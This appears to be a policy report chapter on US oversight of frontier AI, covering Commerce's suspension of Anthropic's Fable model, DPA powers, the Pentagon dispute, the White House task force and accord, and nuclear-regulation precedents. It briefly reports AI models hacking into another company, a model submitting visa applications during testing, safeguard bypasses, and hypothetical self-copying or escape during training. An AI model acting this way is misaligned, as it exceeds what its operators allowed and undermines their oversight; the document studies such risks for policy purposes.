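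Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new safeguard that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The safeguard would also make Fable refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter to the company in which Lutnick based the decision on three commitments: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

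The commitment on future models went well beyond the problem that had prompted the order. Anthropic separately promised designated officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued work it was already doing with the government. But Anthropic made the promises just after its main product had been off the market for more than two weeks, and Commerce obtained the company's commitments without writing a rule that would also bind its competitors.

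### Foreign access, misuse and unsafe behavior

Officials could have had three different risks in mind, and each calls for a different restriction.

| Risk | Reason to fear it in June | Restriction that would fit | Effect of the June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign access | A hostile intelligence service might use or copy the models | Block users with ties to particular countries | Required a license for all foreigners |
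| Misuse by anyone | A user might bypass the safeguards and get help with hacking | Suspend the public model until its developer fixes it | Required no license for Americans at home, though the shutdown stopped them too |
| Unsafe behavior by the model | Officials publicly gave none | Require tests and containment, even for use inside the company | Left American staff free to run the models |

The order's legal grounds concerned foreign access, but the reported trigger was misuse. A way around Fable's safeguards would work as well for an American criminal as for a Chinese officer. The order addressed misuse by Americans only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. With a nationality check, the company could have complied while leaving American criminals with working accounts.

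The reported concerns behind the government's order were all about hacking and access, and unsafe behavior by the model played no visible part. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* compares this proposal with the order.

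The June 2 order has the same gap because it does not ask for tests of whether a model might hack into a company when its operators do not want it to. Officials would need those tests as well as measures of hacking ability, which would show only whether a model can break in. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

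The order is still the closest BIS has come to regulating an American developer for safety. It shows that a security agency will act on a danger in a domestic product when the White House treats it as urgent. But an order about hackers and foreign intelligence services falls within BIS's existing mission, so it gives little reason to expect a similar letter about a model that might escape its developer's control.

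### OpenAI's limited release and the secret framework

On June 25, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch.

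OpenAI said the next day that it was releasing the model first to a small group of partners at the government's request. It presented this as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned to open the model to everyone and that the process was not optimal. The administration approved a wider release on July 8, and the model came out a day later.

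The request does not appear to have been based on export law, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's product within hours. OpenAI may have agreed for security reasons alone, so its consent does not prove that it acted out of fear.

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The government did not publish the final version, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings.

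Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge.

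The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. That may reassure open-source developers, but it leaves out the models that are hardest for a government to withdraw. Commerce could stop Fable because Anthropic still controlled access to it.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticized the idea of "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Large companies had previewed it, but open-source developers mostly had not, so a small developer could not easily tell whether its next model would qualify for review.

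### The charge of de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime that Congress never approved. The administration sets the standards for powerful models and decides who gets them early and when the public can have them. Developers can refuse to take part, but they know about the export-control order on Anthropic's models.

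Kessler's testimony supports this reading. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if the companies did not follow the path in the June order. This makes the framework less voluntary than its text suggests, whatever the motive for the original letter.

In one respect, though, developers are worse off than they would be under a licensing system, because a company with a license can usually rely on it until the government finds a violation or changes the rules. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before the launch, but Commerce stopped the model three days after it came out. CEPA, a policy institute, makes a similar complaint but adds that voluntary frameworks may need coercive powers behind them.

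The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main worry is that a president could abuse secret rules, for example by giving a political party early access to a model before an election or by holding back a company's release to help its competitor. These examples are hypothetical, but a company or party treated this way would have trouble proving it. The think tank wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

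The libertarian Cato Institute reached similar conclusions from opposite premises. It doubted that the export provisions were meant for AI models. Cato also argued that if the administration thought such restrictions lawful and necessary, the administration should have applied them to other laboratories' models with similar hacking abilities.

### A fast power without a standard

Someone who fears catastrophe could find the episode encouraging. Officials heard about a possible danger on a Thursday and had the model offline by Friday night, although Anthropic says it had hundreds of millions of users. Under the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024, a dangerous test result in September might not have reached officials until November. Even if Commerce's legal theory was weak, Anthropic complied before disputing the order.

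Hoefer gives a good reason to value that speed. Some people would restrict a model only if it gives attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. Others would restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if similar models exist. The narrower test avoids pointless bans, but a government that waits for proof may act too late, because it cannot take back an ability that has already spread. Anthropic relied on the narrower test in its defense, and Commerce never said which test it was using.

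That omission is the best evidence for the critics. CAISI was already testing advanced models, as Hoefer points out, but no published standard linked test results to specific restrictions. The letter set no target for Anthropic to meet. Other developers, some of whose models could apparently do the same things, could not tell whether their models would be restricted next.

A mistaken order also does harm. William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at Commerce, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push foreign buyers toward other suppliers, as they did with satellites and encryption. European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. If customers moved to models from less careful developers, the order could have increased the risk of misuse.

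Commerce could have done better without a new statute. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it and place models with those features in a temporary category on its control list. Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it, and how hard it is to find. A developer should not set the standard for its own product, but CAISI could adapt these criteria and BIS could say what score would justify a suspension.

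A standard for bypasses still would not give BIS power over a model that American staff run inside an American company, or over the training of the next model. BIS's power over public models may also shrink. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. Once Anthropic can check these reliably, a letter with the same wording would cut off foreigners but leave the model running for Americans, even if its safeguards were faulty.

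## The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

Export law gives the government little power over chips that stay in the United States, but Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) applies to them directly. It lets the president steer what American companies supply, and to whom, for national defense. BIS used section 705 of the Act to ask AI developers questions, whereas Title I lets the government give orders. The Defense Department regularly uses Title I to buy weapons.

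### Priorities and allocations

The priorities power lets an agency put a rating on a contract, and the supplier must then fill that contract before any unrated one. According to LawAI, the two ratings are DO and DX, and DX orders also go ahead of DO orders. The allocations power is broader and lets the government decide how companies distribute or use materials, services and facilities. Six federal agencies hold these powers. BIS, the export-control bureau, administers the regulations they follow, so it already runs a system that could cover chips inside the United States.

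Those regulations describe three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside reserves capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. An allotment caps how much of something a company may use for a stated purpose. A directive can require a company to stop using certain materials or facilities, or to use them for something else.

According to guidance that LawAI quotes, officials can also use Title I to protect against or respond to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and "catastrophic disasters". An AI accident with no enemy behind it fits that last category better than anything in the Export Control Reform Act.

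But Congress wrote Title I to deal with shortages, not dangerous training runs. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that meeting defense needs in any other way would seriously disrupt the civilian supply.

### One data center, two orders

Suppose a cloud company in Texas owns 20,000 chips, each with a TPP of 16,000, and rents all of them to an American developer for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. At a third of full speed, the run takes about 87 days.

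Partway through, the Air Force needs 6,000 of the chips for 30 days to train a model that recognizes incoming missiles, a job of about 10²⁵ operations. It places a DO-rated order, and the cloud company has to move the chips to the new job. The developer continues on the other 14,000 and finishes nine days late. It cannot win damages from the cloud company for the delay, because the DPA protects companies that comply with orders placed under it.

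Suppose the Air Force doesn't need any chips, but early tests show that the developer's model tries to copy itself to other servers, and officials want the training to stop. They could place rated orders for all 20,000 chips, but they would need enough real defense work to keep the chips in use for as long as they wanted to keep the developer out. Assuming each chip costs $2 an hour, this would cost about $29 million a month. Meanwhile, the developer could rent chips elsewhere and resume training from its last saved copy of the weights. If the developer trained on its own chips and had not recently rented any out, it could probably refuse the order, because the regulations let a company turn down orders for things it provides only for its own use.

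An allocation order would be more direct. LawAI describes two versions, in which BIS could either reserve scarce chips for companies that met its licensing requirements or order companies that did not to put other work ahead of potentially dangerous models. In the Texas case, a directive could forbid the developer and its suppliers from using any chips for this run. The government would then have to explain why a law about shortages applied. It could say that chips are scarce and that military projects need them. That might be true, but a judge could see that the shortage was not the reason for the order.

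Only the Air Force's order resembles what the government has done before. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used priority ratings to make companies produce masks and ventilators on the government's schedule and to speed up supplies for vaccine development. A rating for cloud computing would apply the same kind of order to a new product. LawAI says that using Title I to license AI development would be "unprecedentedly aggressive".

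LawAI also says that the government has not used the allocations power since the end of the Cold War, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in an April 2020 rule that reserved certain masks and gloves for domestic use and barred their export without the agency's approval. That rule is a precedent for withholding goods from foreign buyers so that Americans can have them. Stopping an American company from using chips in the United States would go much further.

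Title I also gives officials no way to find out whether a model is dangerous. However, section 703 of the DPA lets agency heads hire experts outside the normal civil service and pay them more. An agency could recruit people able to judge test results this way, if its leaders wanted such advice.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

In the Defense Department's best-known conflict with an AI developer, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

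In February 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the department had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the DPA to force it to remove its limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. But a military can need a product and still distrust the company that controls it. A priority rating under the DPA puts a customer's orders first, but it is much less clear that it can make a supplier change its product or drop its terms of use.

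The department chose the supply-chain label, which it can use to keep a supplier's products out of its systems and contracts. It acted under two laws that define supply-chain risk differently. The narrower definition covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. The broader one covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", which can include an American supplier with no foreign ties.

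Anthropic challenged both designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under the narrower law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. According to HSF Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and a month later the ruling still stood.

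The government has a serious argument. A company that sells a tank loses control of it on delivery, but an AI developer can often change a model afterward, add a filter or cut off access. If Anthropic objected to an operation, commanders might learn only in the middle of it that they could no longer use the model. The military would have to plan for this even if Anthropic never did it. Another objection is that elected officials and the courts, rather than a company's executives, should decide what the armed forces may do. Someone worried about the misuse of AI might agree, because a private company that could secretly disable military systems would also be dangerous.

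The argument covers too many companies, because any developer that hosts or updates its own models can influence them. Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly in having said openly what it would not support, which makes the California court's finding of retaliation plausible. If the department had been worried only about reliability, it could have bought from another company or insisted on a copy that it ran and updated itself. The appeals ruling could still be right about the law, because Anthropic could in fact change its models, whatever the officials' motives.

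Military officials treated a safety limit as a security risk in this case because a developer must keep some control over a model to enforce limits on it. They saw that control as an outsider's power over their operations, and the broader law did not require the outsider to be an enemy. A developer also uses this control to repair a faulty safeguard or shut down a model that misbehaves. In June, Commerce had treated Anthropic's control over its models as a protection, and relied on it when pressing the company to withdraw Fable.

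This could reduce safety. Developers that want defense contracts now have a reason to promise fewer limits and to give up their ability to intervene after delivery. If a model delivered on those terms began to act against its operators' wishes, the developers, who understand it best, might be unable to correct it, unless the military had built its own controls.

The case is weaker evidence about how the department would respond to other safety measures. Anthropic's two limits concerned what soldiers and officials might do with a model that worked as intended, and the department rejected a supplier's veto over that. The military has no reason to want a model that escapes its operators' control, and it might welcome tests or containment that made a model more dependable.

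### A task force led by the intelligence director

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a federal task force on AI, which he called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who became the government's personnel director in 2025. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

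Little in the announcement suggested that the Force would work on safety. Trump said it would coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI but did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted. AFP's headline, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), gives another expected aim. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described the Force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

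The Force's first action was nevertheless about safety. It told AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and to correct it immediately, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The Force acted because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. Its leaders warned all the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

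This counts against the prediction that a security body will ignore accidents that involve no adversary. The reported problem was the model's own conduct, and nobody blamed a foreign buyer or a spy. The Force may have noticed this accident because it reached the government directly through the State Department, which handles visas. The Force might never have learned of a similar failure that stayed inside a laboratory.

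The Force's plans are in line with its first action. At its first official meeting, on October 15, it adopted a charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last subject comes close to loss of control, which the June order on Anthropic did not address. The Force has 120 days from the meeting, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology.

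So far the Force's instructions depend on its members' influence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Some members run agencies with legal powers. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and LawAI ranked its consumer-protection authority among the more promising existing tools for overseeing AI. But each agency would have to stay within its own statute, and the Force's chair has no power to license chips or models.

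Getting information from the laboratories may be a bigger problem. Stan reports that Michael, who also represented the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, will build the system laboratories will use to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A company that promptly reports a failure will be giving evidence of its own unreliability to a senior official of a department that has already excluded one developer as a security risk. Air-safety officials in many countries address a similar fear of reporting by promising not to punish people for honest reports. In its public warning, the Force threatened companies that report late but offered nothing to those that report early.

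### The accord and its deadlines

Five days before Trump announced the Force, he and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, now run a working group on the accord.

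Under the accord, each company promises to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. But on the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development.

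The accord had no dates until December 3, when the Force and the six companies agreed on the schedule below. The schedule comes from a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
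| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The December 31 deadline has no legal force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so it depends on the people who signed it. One of them, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, stepped down less than two months later, although Nvidia took part in setting the December schedule.

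The accord could still have some practical force. A dated public promise is easy to check, and a company that broke it would embarrass itself in front of customers, investors and the White House. If the company advertised an audit that it never arranged, it might also face a claim that it deceived the public. After the June letter to Anthropic, none of the six companies can be sure that officials would ignore a missed deadline, even though the accord doesn't specify a response.

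Meeting the deadline will be easier than making the audits useful. A company can comply by signing a contract on December 31, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Officials will learn very little about the models from the number of auditors hired by New Year. The dates are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls being audited. Those standards are internal, so a company with lax ones could pass an audit that a stricter company would fail.

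Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and cited recent hacking incidents involving the companies' models. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Their criticism fairly describes what the accord can compel. A defender could answer that auditors with real access to models might establish a practice that Congress could later turn into law.

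The accord also does little about computing power. Nvidia signed it, but its reported terms don't limit who may buy or rent chips. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest suppliers of cloud computing, have not signed. An auditor who found a dangerous model could tell the company's board, but the accord gives nobody outside the company the right to cut off its access to chips.

Section 708 of the DPA could somewhat strengthen voluntary cooperation, though developers could still stay out. It lets companies make agreements for national defense with the president's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. LawAI suggests that developers could use it to share information about dangerous abilities, adopt common safety standards, or agree to pause or slow the growth of their training runs. Without that protection, a joint slowdown might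 look like an illegal agreement between competitors.

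## The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

None of the defense and intelligence bodies with a role in AI has safety as its only job. The same was true of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built nuclear weapons, promoted commercial reactors and regulated the safety of both until Congress abolished it in 1974. A new independent agency then took over safety at commercial plants, while the weapons program continued to regulate its own safety. The split therefore allows a comparison between a separate regulator and a security agency that regulates itself.

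### Three jobs in one commission

The Army ran the wartime bomb program without any outside safety oversight. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the program to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilian commissioners, but made weapons its priority. The AEC spent 70 percent of its money on weapons development in its first 15 years, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009). The Act also required the commission to protect health and life, but let it write its own safety rules and enforce them on itself. In 1948 a panel of advisers, whom the commission was free to ignore, warned that its ways of disposing of contaminated waste, "if continued for decades", would cause the gravest problems.

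A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, let private companies own reactors and required the AEC both to encourage those companies and to license their plants. A company needed one permit to build a reactor and another to fuel and run it. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that weapons work, industry promotion and safety regulation proved incompatible within one agency. They were historians at the agency that inherited the safety work, so they had some reason to approve of the split, but their account of the AEC's decisions supports the conclusion.

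In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental "fast breeder" reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert advisers reported that they lacked the information to assure the public's safety. The commissioners voted three to one to grant the construction permit anyway. The chairman had already told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking. One commissioner in the majority admitted that permits ordinarily came only after such safety questions were settled, but feared delaying an important program. The AEC also refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the advisers' report.

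Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the AEC to hold public hearings on reactor applications and publish the advisers' reports. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because their sponsor had attached them to a bill it wanted, which insured the industry against the cost of a major accident.

### The emergency-cooling hearings

A reactor's core stays hot after shutdown because radioactive decay continues. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency systems have to flood the core before it melts. For early reactors, engineers expected the thick containment building to hold in the radioactivity even if those systems failed. But the plants utilities ordered in the 1960s were several times larger, and in 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that a melted core could break through the containment. Public safety now depended mainly on emergency cooling that nobody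 had tested at full scale.

The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho to study the problem, but it diverted money from that project to breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a simulated core nine inches long, one-sixteenth the length of a real one. They heated it electrically, let the water escape and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

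The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that the emergency systems would fail. AEC safety staff took the results seriously, and in June 1971 the commission issued interim rules that would force some plants to run at lower power. But it had tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress. It was under pressure to license plants faster, and its chairman was seeking the president's support for the breeder program. Walker and Wellock think this haste and secrecy lent support to the charge that the AEC put promoting nuclear power ahead of safety.

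Critics called the interim rules vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories also had doubts. Starting in early 1972, the commission held 135 days of hearings over a year and a half. The final rule made only small, though important, changes. The hearings did more damage to the AEC's reputation, because they showed the public that the agency's experts disagreed about whether the rules were adequate.

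In 1957 congressional staff considered separate agencies but advised against them because there were too few qualified people to staff a purely regulatory body. By the 1970s the industry was much larger, and people other than its opponents also wanted a change. After the Arab oil embargo, President Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors, presumably to speed up the process. The House approved the final bill by 372 votes to 1, and members could support it without agreeing that the AEC had neglected safety.

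### What each successor received

U.S. Congress' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) declares that separating licensing and regulation from the AEC's other work is in the public interest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975. Nearly everything else went to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

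| Activity | Who ran it after the split | Who regulated its safety |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial reactors | Private and public utilities | NRC |
| New demonstration reactors supplying the power grid | ERDA | NRC |
| Long-term storage of ERDA's most radioactive waste | ERDA | NRC |
| Weapons plants and the reactors that made plutonium for them | ERDA | ERDA |

The NRC has five members who serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Under the Act, the president may remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress also gave the commission its own research office and told other agencies to share information and facilities with it, so it would not have to rely on the industry for knowledge.

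Section 206 requires managers of nuclear companies to notify the NRC immediately if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. Those who knowingly fail to do so face a fine. BIS's 2024 proposal for AI developers included no such duty.

### Commercial plants after 1975

The split removed the officials who could overrule inspectors for the sake of reactor development. It did not immediately change how inspectors worked, because the AEC's regulatory staff and rules moved to the NRC intact.

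Splitting the commission did not prevent the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The emergency system worked as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut its flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and warned operators.

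The NRC then suspended new operating licenses for almost a year. It set up an office to study data from working plants, stationed at least two inspectors at each site, and tightened its requirements for training operators and planning evacuations. The NRC, an independent regulator, had missed the danger but changed its practices once an accident exposed it.

### The weapons-plant exception

The Department of Energy was much slower to learn from Three Mile Island. In 1981 an internal review found that it had not updated its policies to match the NRC's new standards and had made only isolated corrections at its reactors. The department was also expanding weapons production under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and the plants put off maintenance and upgrades to meet demand. Its contractors tended to treat safety orders as goals to reach eventually. The department could in theory cancel their contracts,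 but it depended on them for weapons.

Outsiders discovered the results in the 1980s. Documents made public in 1983 showed that a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had released 2.4 million pounds of mercury. At a uranium plant in Ohio, workers had spread about 50,000 gallons of contaminated waste oil over ten years and tilled it into the soil. The department argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it from hazardous-waste law, but a federal court rejected that argument in 1984.

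The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led Congress to examine the department's reactors more closely. The reactors that made plutonium and tritium for weapons had filters instead of containment buildings, although the AEC's advisers had called containment "essential" for one of them in the late 1950s. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 1987 that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems, partly because its own staff had less technical expertise.

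This neglect eventually hurt the security mission as well. By 1989 all the major production facilities had shut down for safety reasons, including the country's only source of tritium, an ingredient of nuclear weapons that decays over time.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside body in September 1988 in response to concern about protecting workers and the public, according to the board's *Our Mission and History*. Its five experts can investigate, issue subpoenas and publish recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer but may reject. Some officials had feared that a full regulator would hold up production and so amount to "unilateral disarmament". Under the US Code's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* subchapter, the board cannot delay plant construction, and its work does not cover the safety of the weapons themselves. The board later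 defended these limits, arguing that outside regulation could delay weapons work and harm national security.

Offenhauer reports that energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation the board made in its first two decades. This suggests that an adviser can have real influence if officials have to answer it in public. However, the board commissioned Offenhauer's history, and a secretary who accepts a recommendation may still be slow to carry it out.

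Commercial and weapons plants began to diverge after 1954, when Congress required licenses only for private reactors, so the 1974 split does not explain the whole difference between them. Licensing forced the AEC to write clear standards and gave citizens hearings, after which they could sue. Secrecy protected the weapons plants from all of this. An independent regulator that worked in secret and issued no licenses might have achieved much less than the NRC did.

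### Too cautious or too lenient

Critics say the NRC's single mission has made it too cautious and too expensive. People blame the regulator for a reactor accident but give its staff little credit for a safe plant that opens on time. In a May 2025 order on the commission, President Trump accused it of guarding against remote risks in ways that greatly harmed the economy and national security. He noted that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation, compared with 133 completed reactors that the government had authorized between 1954 and 1978. He also objected that the commission charges applicants by the hour, which gives it little financial reason to hurry.

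The dates weaken part of this argument. Under the AEC, the average construction-permit review had already lengthened from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, because the number of cases grew far faster than the staff. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, before Three Mile Island and the stricter rules that followed it. High costs and public opposition also discouraged them. The NRC still licensed more than 40 reactors in the nine years after it resumed full-power licensing in 1980. The two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licenses in 2012 but entered service only in 2023 and 2024, largely because of construction problems. Still, the rules may have made building more expensive, and a count of licenses would miss companies that never applied.

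Others have accused the NRC of being too lenient. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not fully made. The commission had classed some of them as resolved as early as 1978. Both criticisms could be right, since a regulator can be slow to approve new designs and also fail to enforce repairs at old plants.

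In the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, Congress partly accepted the argument that nuclear regulation was too cautious. It told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The law also reduced fees for developers of advanced reactors. Safety remained part of the mission, but the commission now had to consider the downsides of refusing or delaying a plant.

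Trump went further in 2025 by reducing the independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In February he required independent agencies to submit significant rules for White House review. In May he ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to cut its expert advisory committee, which had objected to the Detroit reactor in 1956, to the legal minimum. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, who said the president had given no cause.

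A separate order in May 2025 directed the Department of Energy to approve some test reactors outside its national laboratories under its own authority, and set a goal of starting at least three by July 4, 2026. For those reactors, one department again has both of the jobs that Congress separated in 1974.

### Nuclear reactors and AI compute

BIS does not have the AEC's main conflict, because it restricts chip exports more than it promotes them. It faces some commercial pressure, as the reportedly hurried approvals of H200 sales suggest. But the larger danger is that work against foreign adversaries will crowd out safety, so the weapons plants are a closer comparison than the commercial ones. The Pentagon resembles the old Energy Department more than BIS does, since it wants to use the models itself and a delay would hurt its own work.

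The weapons program and AI oversight also have secrecy in common. The weapons plants improved after courts, journalists and Congress learned what had happened there. The Defense Production Act generally bars officials from publishing what AI developers tell them, and the White House has kept its framework for testing models secret. A new regulator with the same restrictions would struggle to show the public that it was doing its job.

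Unlike AI, nuclear technology began as a government monopoly. The AEC owned the first reactors and ran the laboratories that studied them, so Congress had an experienced regulatory staff to transfer in 1974. BIS has licensing officers and investigators but no comparable staff who can judge whether a model is safe. CAISI's testers come closest, and much of the expertise is inside the companies. The 1957 objection that there were too few experts for a separate agency is therefore stronger for AI than it was for nuclear power in 1974. Congress could reduce the problem by giving an AI regulator its own research staff and access to the companies' models, much as it gave the NRC a research office and access to federal facilities.

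AI also has no equivalent of the licensed reactor site. A reactor stays in one place, and the NRC can refuse to let it start. No federal safety license covers a data center, and the same building may train a dangerous model one month and run a shopping website the next. A developer can move a training run to other chips, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, so inspecting only the site would miss most of what regulators need to know.

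The two-step license is easier to adapt to AI. A developer would need one approval before a large training run and another before using or releasing the model. The Detroit case shows the risk of approving the first step while safety questions remain open, because a company that has spent heavily on training will press hard for the second approval. With AI, the first step can itself be dangerous, since a model might escape during training or testing, whereas a reactor cannot melt down before it is fueled.

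A defense exemption would also do more damage in AI than in nuclear energy. The reactors that made plutonium were mostly separate from those that supplied electricity, so Congress could exempt them and still regulate the power reactors. AI developers sell the Pentagon and the public closely related models, often trained on the same chips. If a law creating a civilian AI regulator exempted defense work, a developer could train its riskiest model under a military contract and later adapt it for the public.

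## Civilian regulators that use computing thresholds

The European Union, California and New York have each put a civilian office in charge of safety rules for the most advanced AI models. All three use a compute threshold to decide which developers the rules cover. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These offices must consider whether a model is dangerous, a duty BIS does not have, but they do not control chips. Their laws also leave gaps for defense work. The EU law exempts AI systems used only for military purposes, and the state laws do not count lawful federal activity as a source of catastrophic risk.

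### Europe's presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that the models' advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, public security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's 2023 reporting order. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model poses no such risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the category on other grounds, such as how many people use it.

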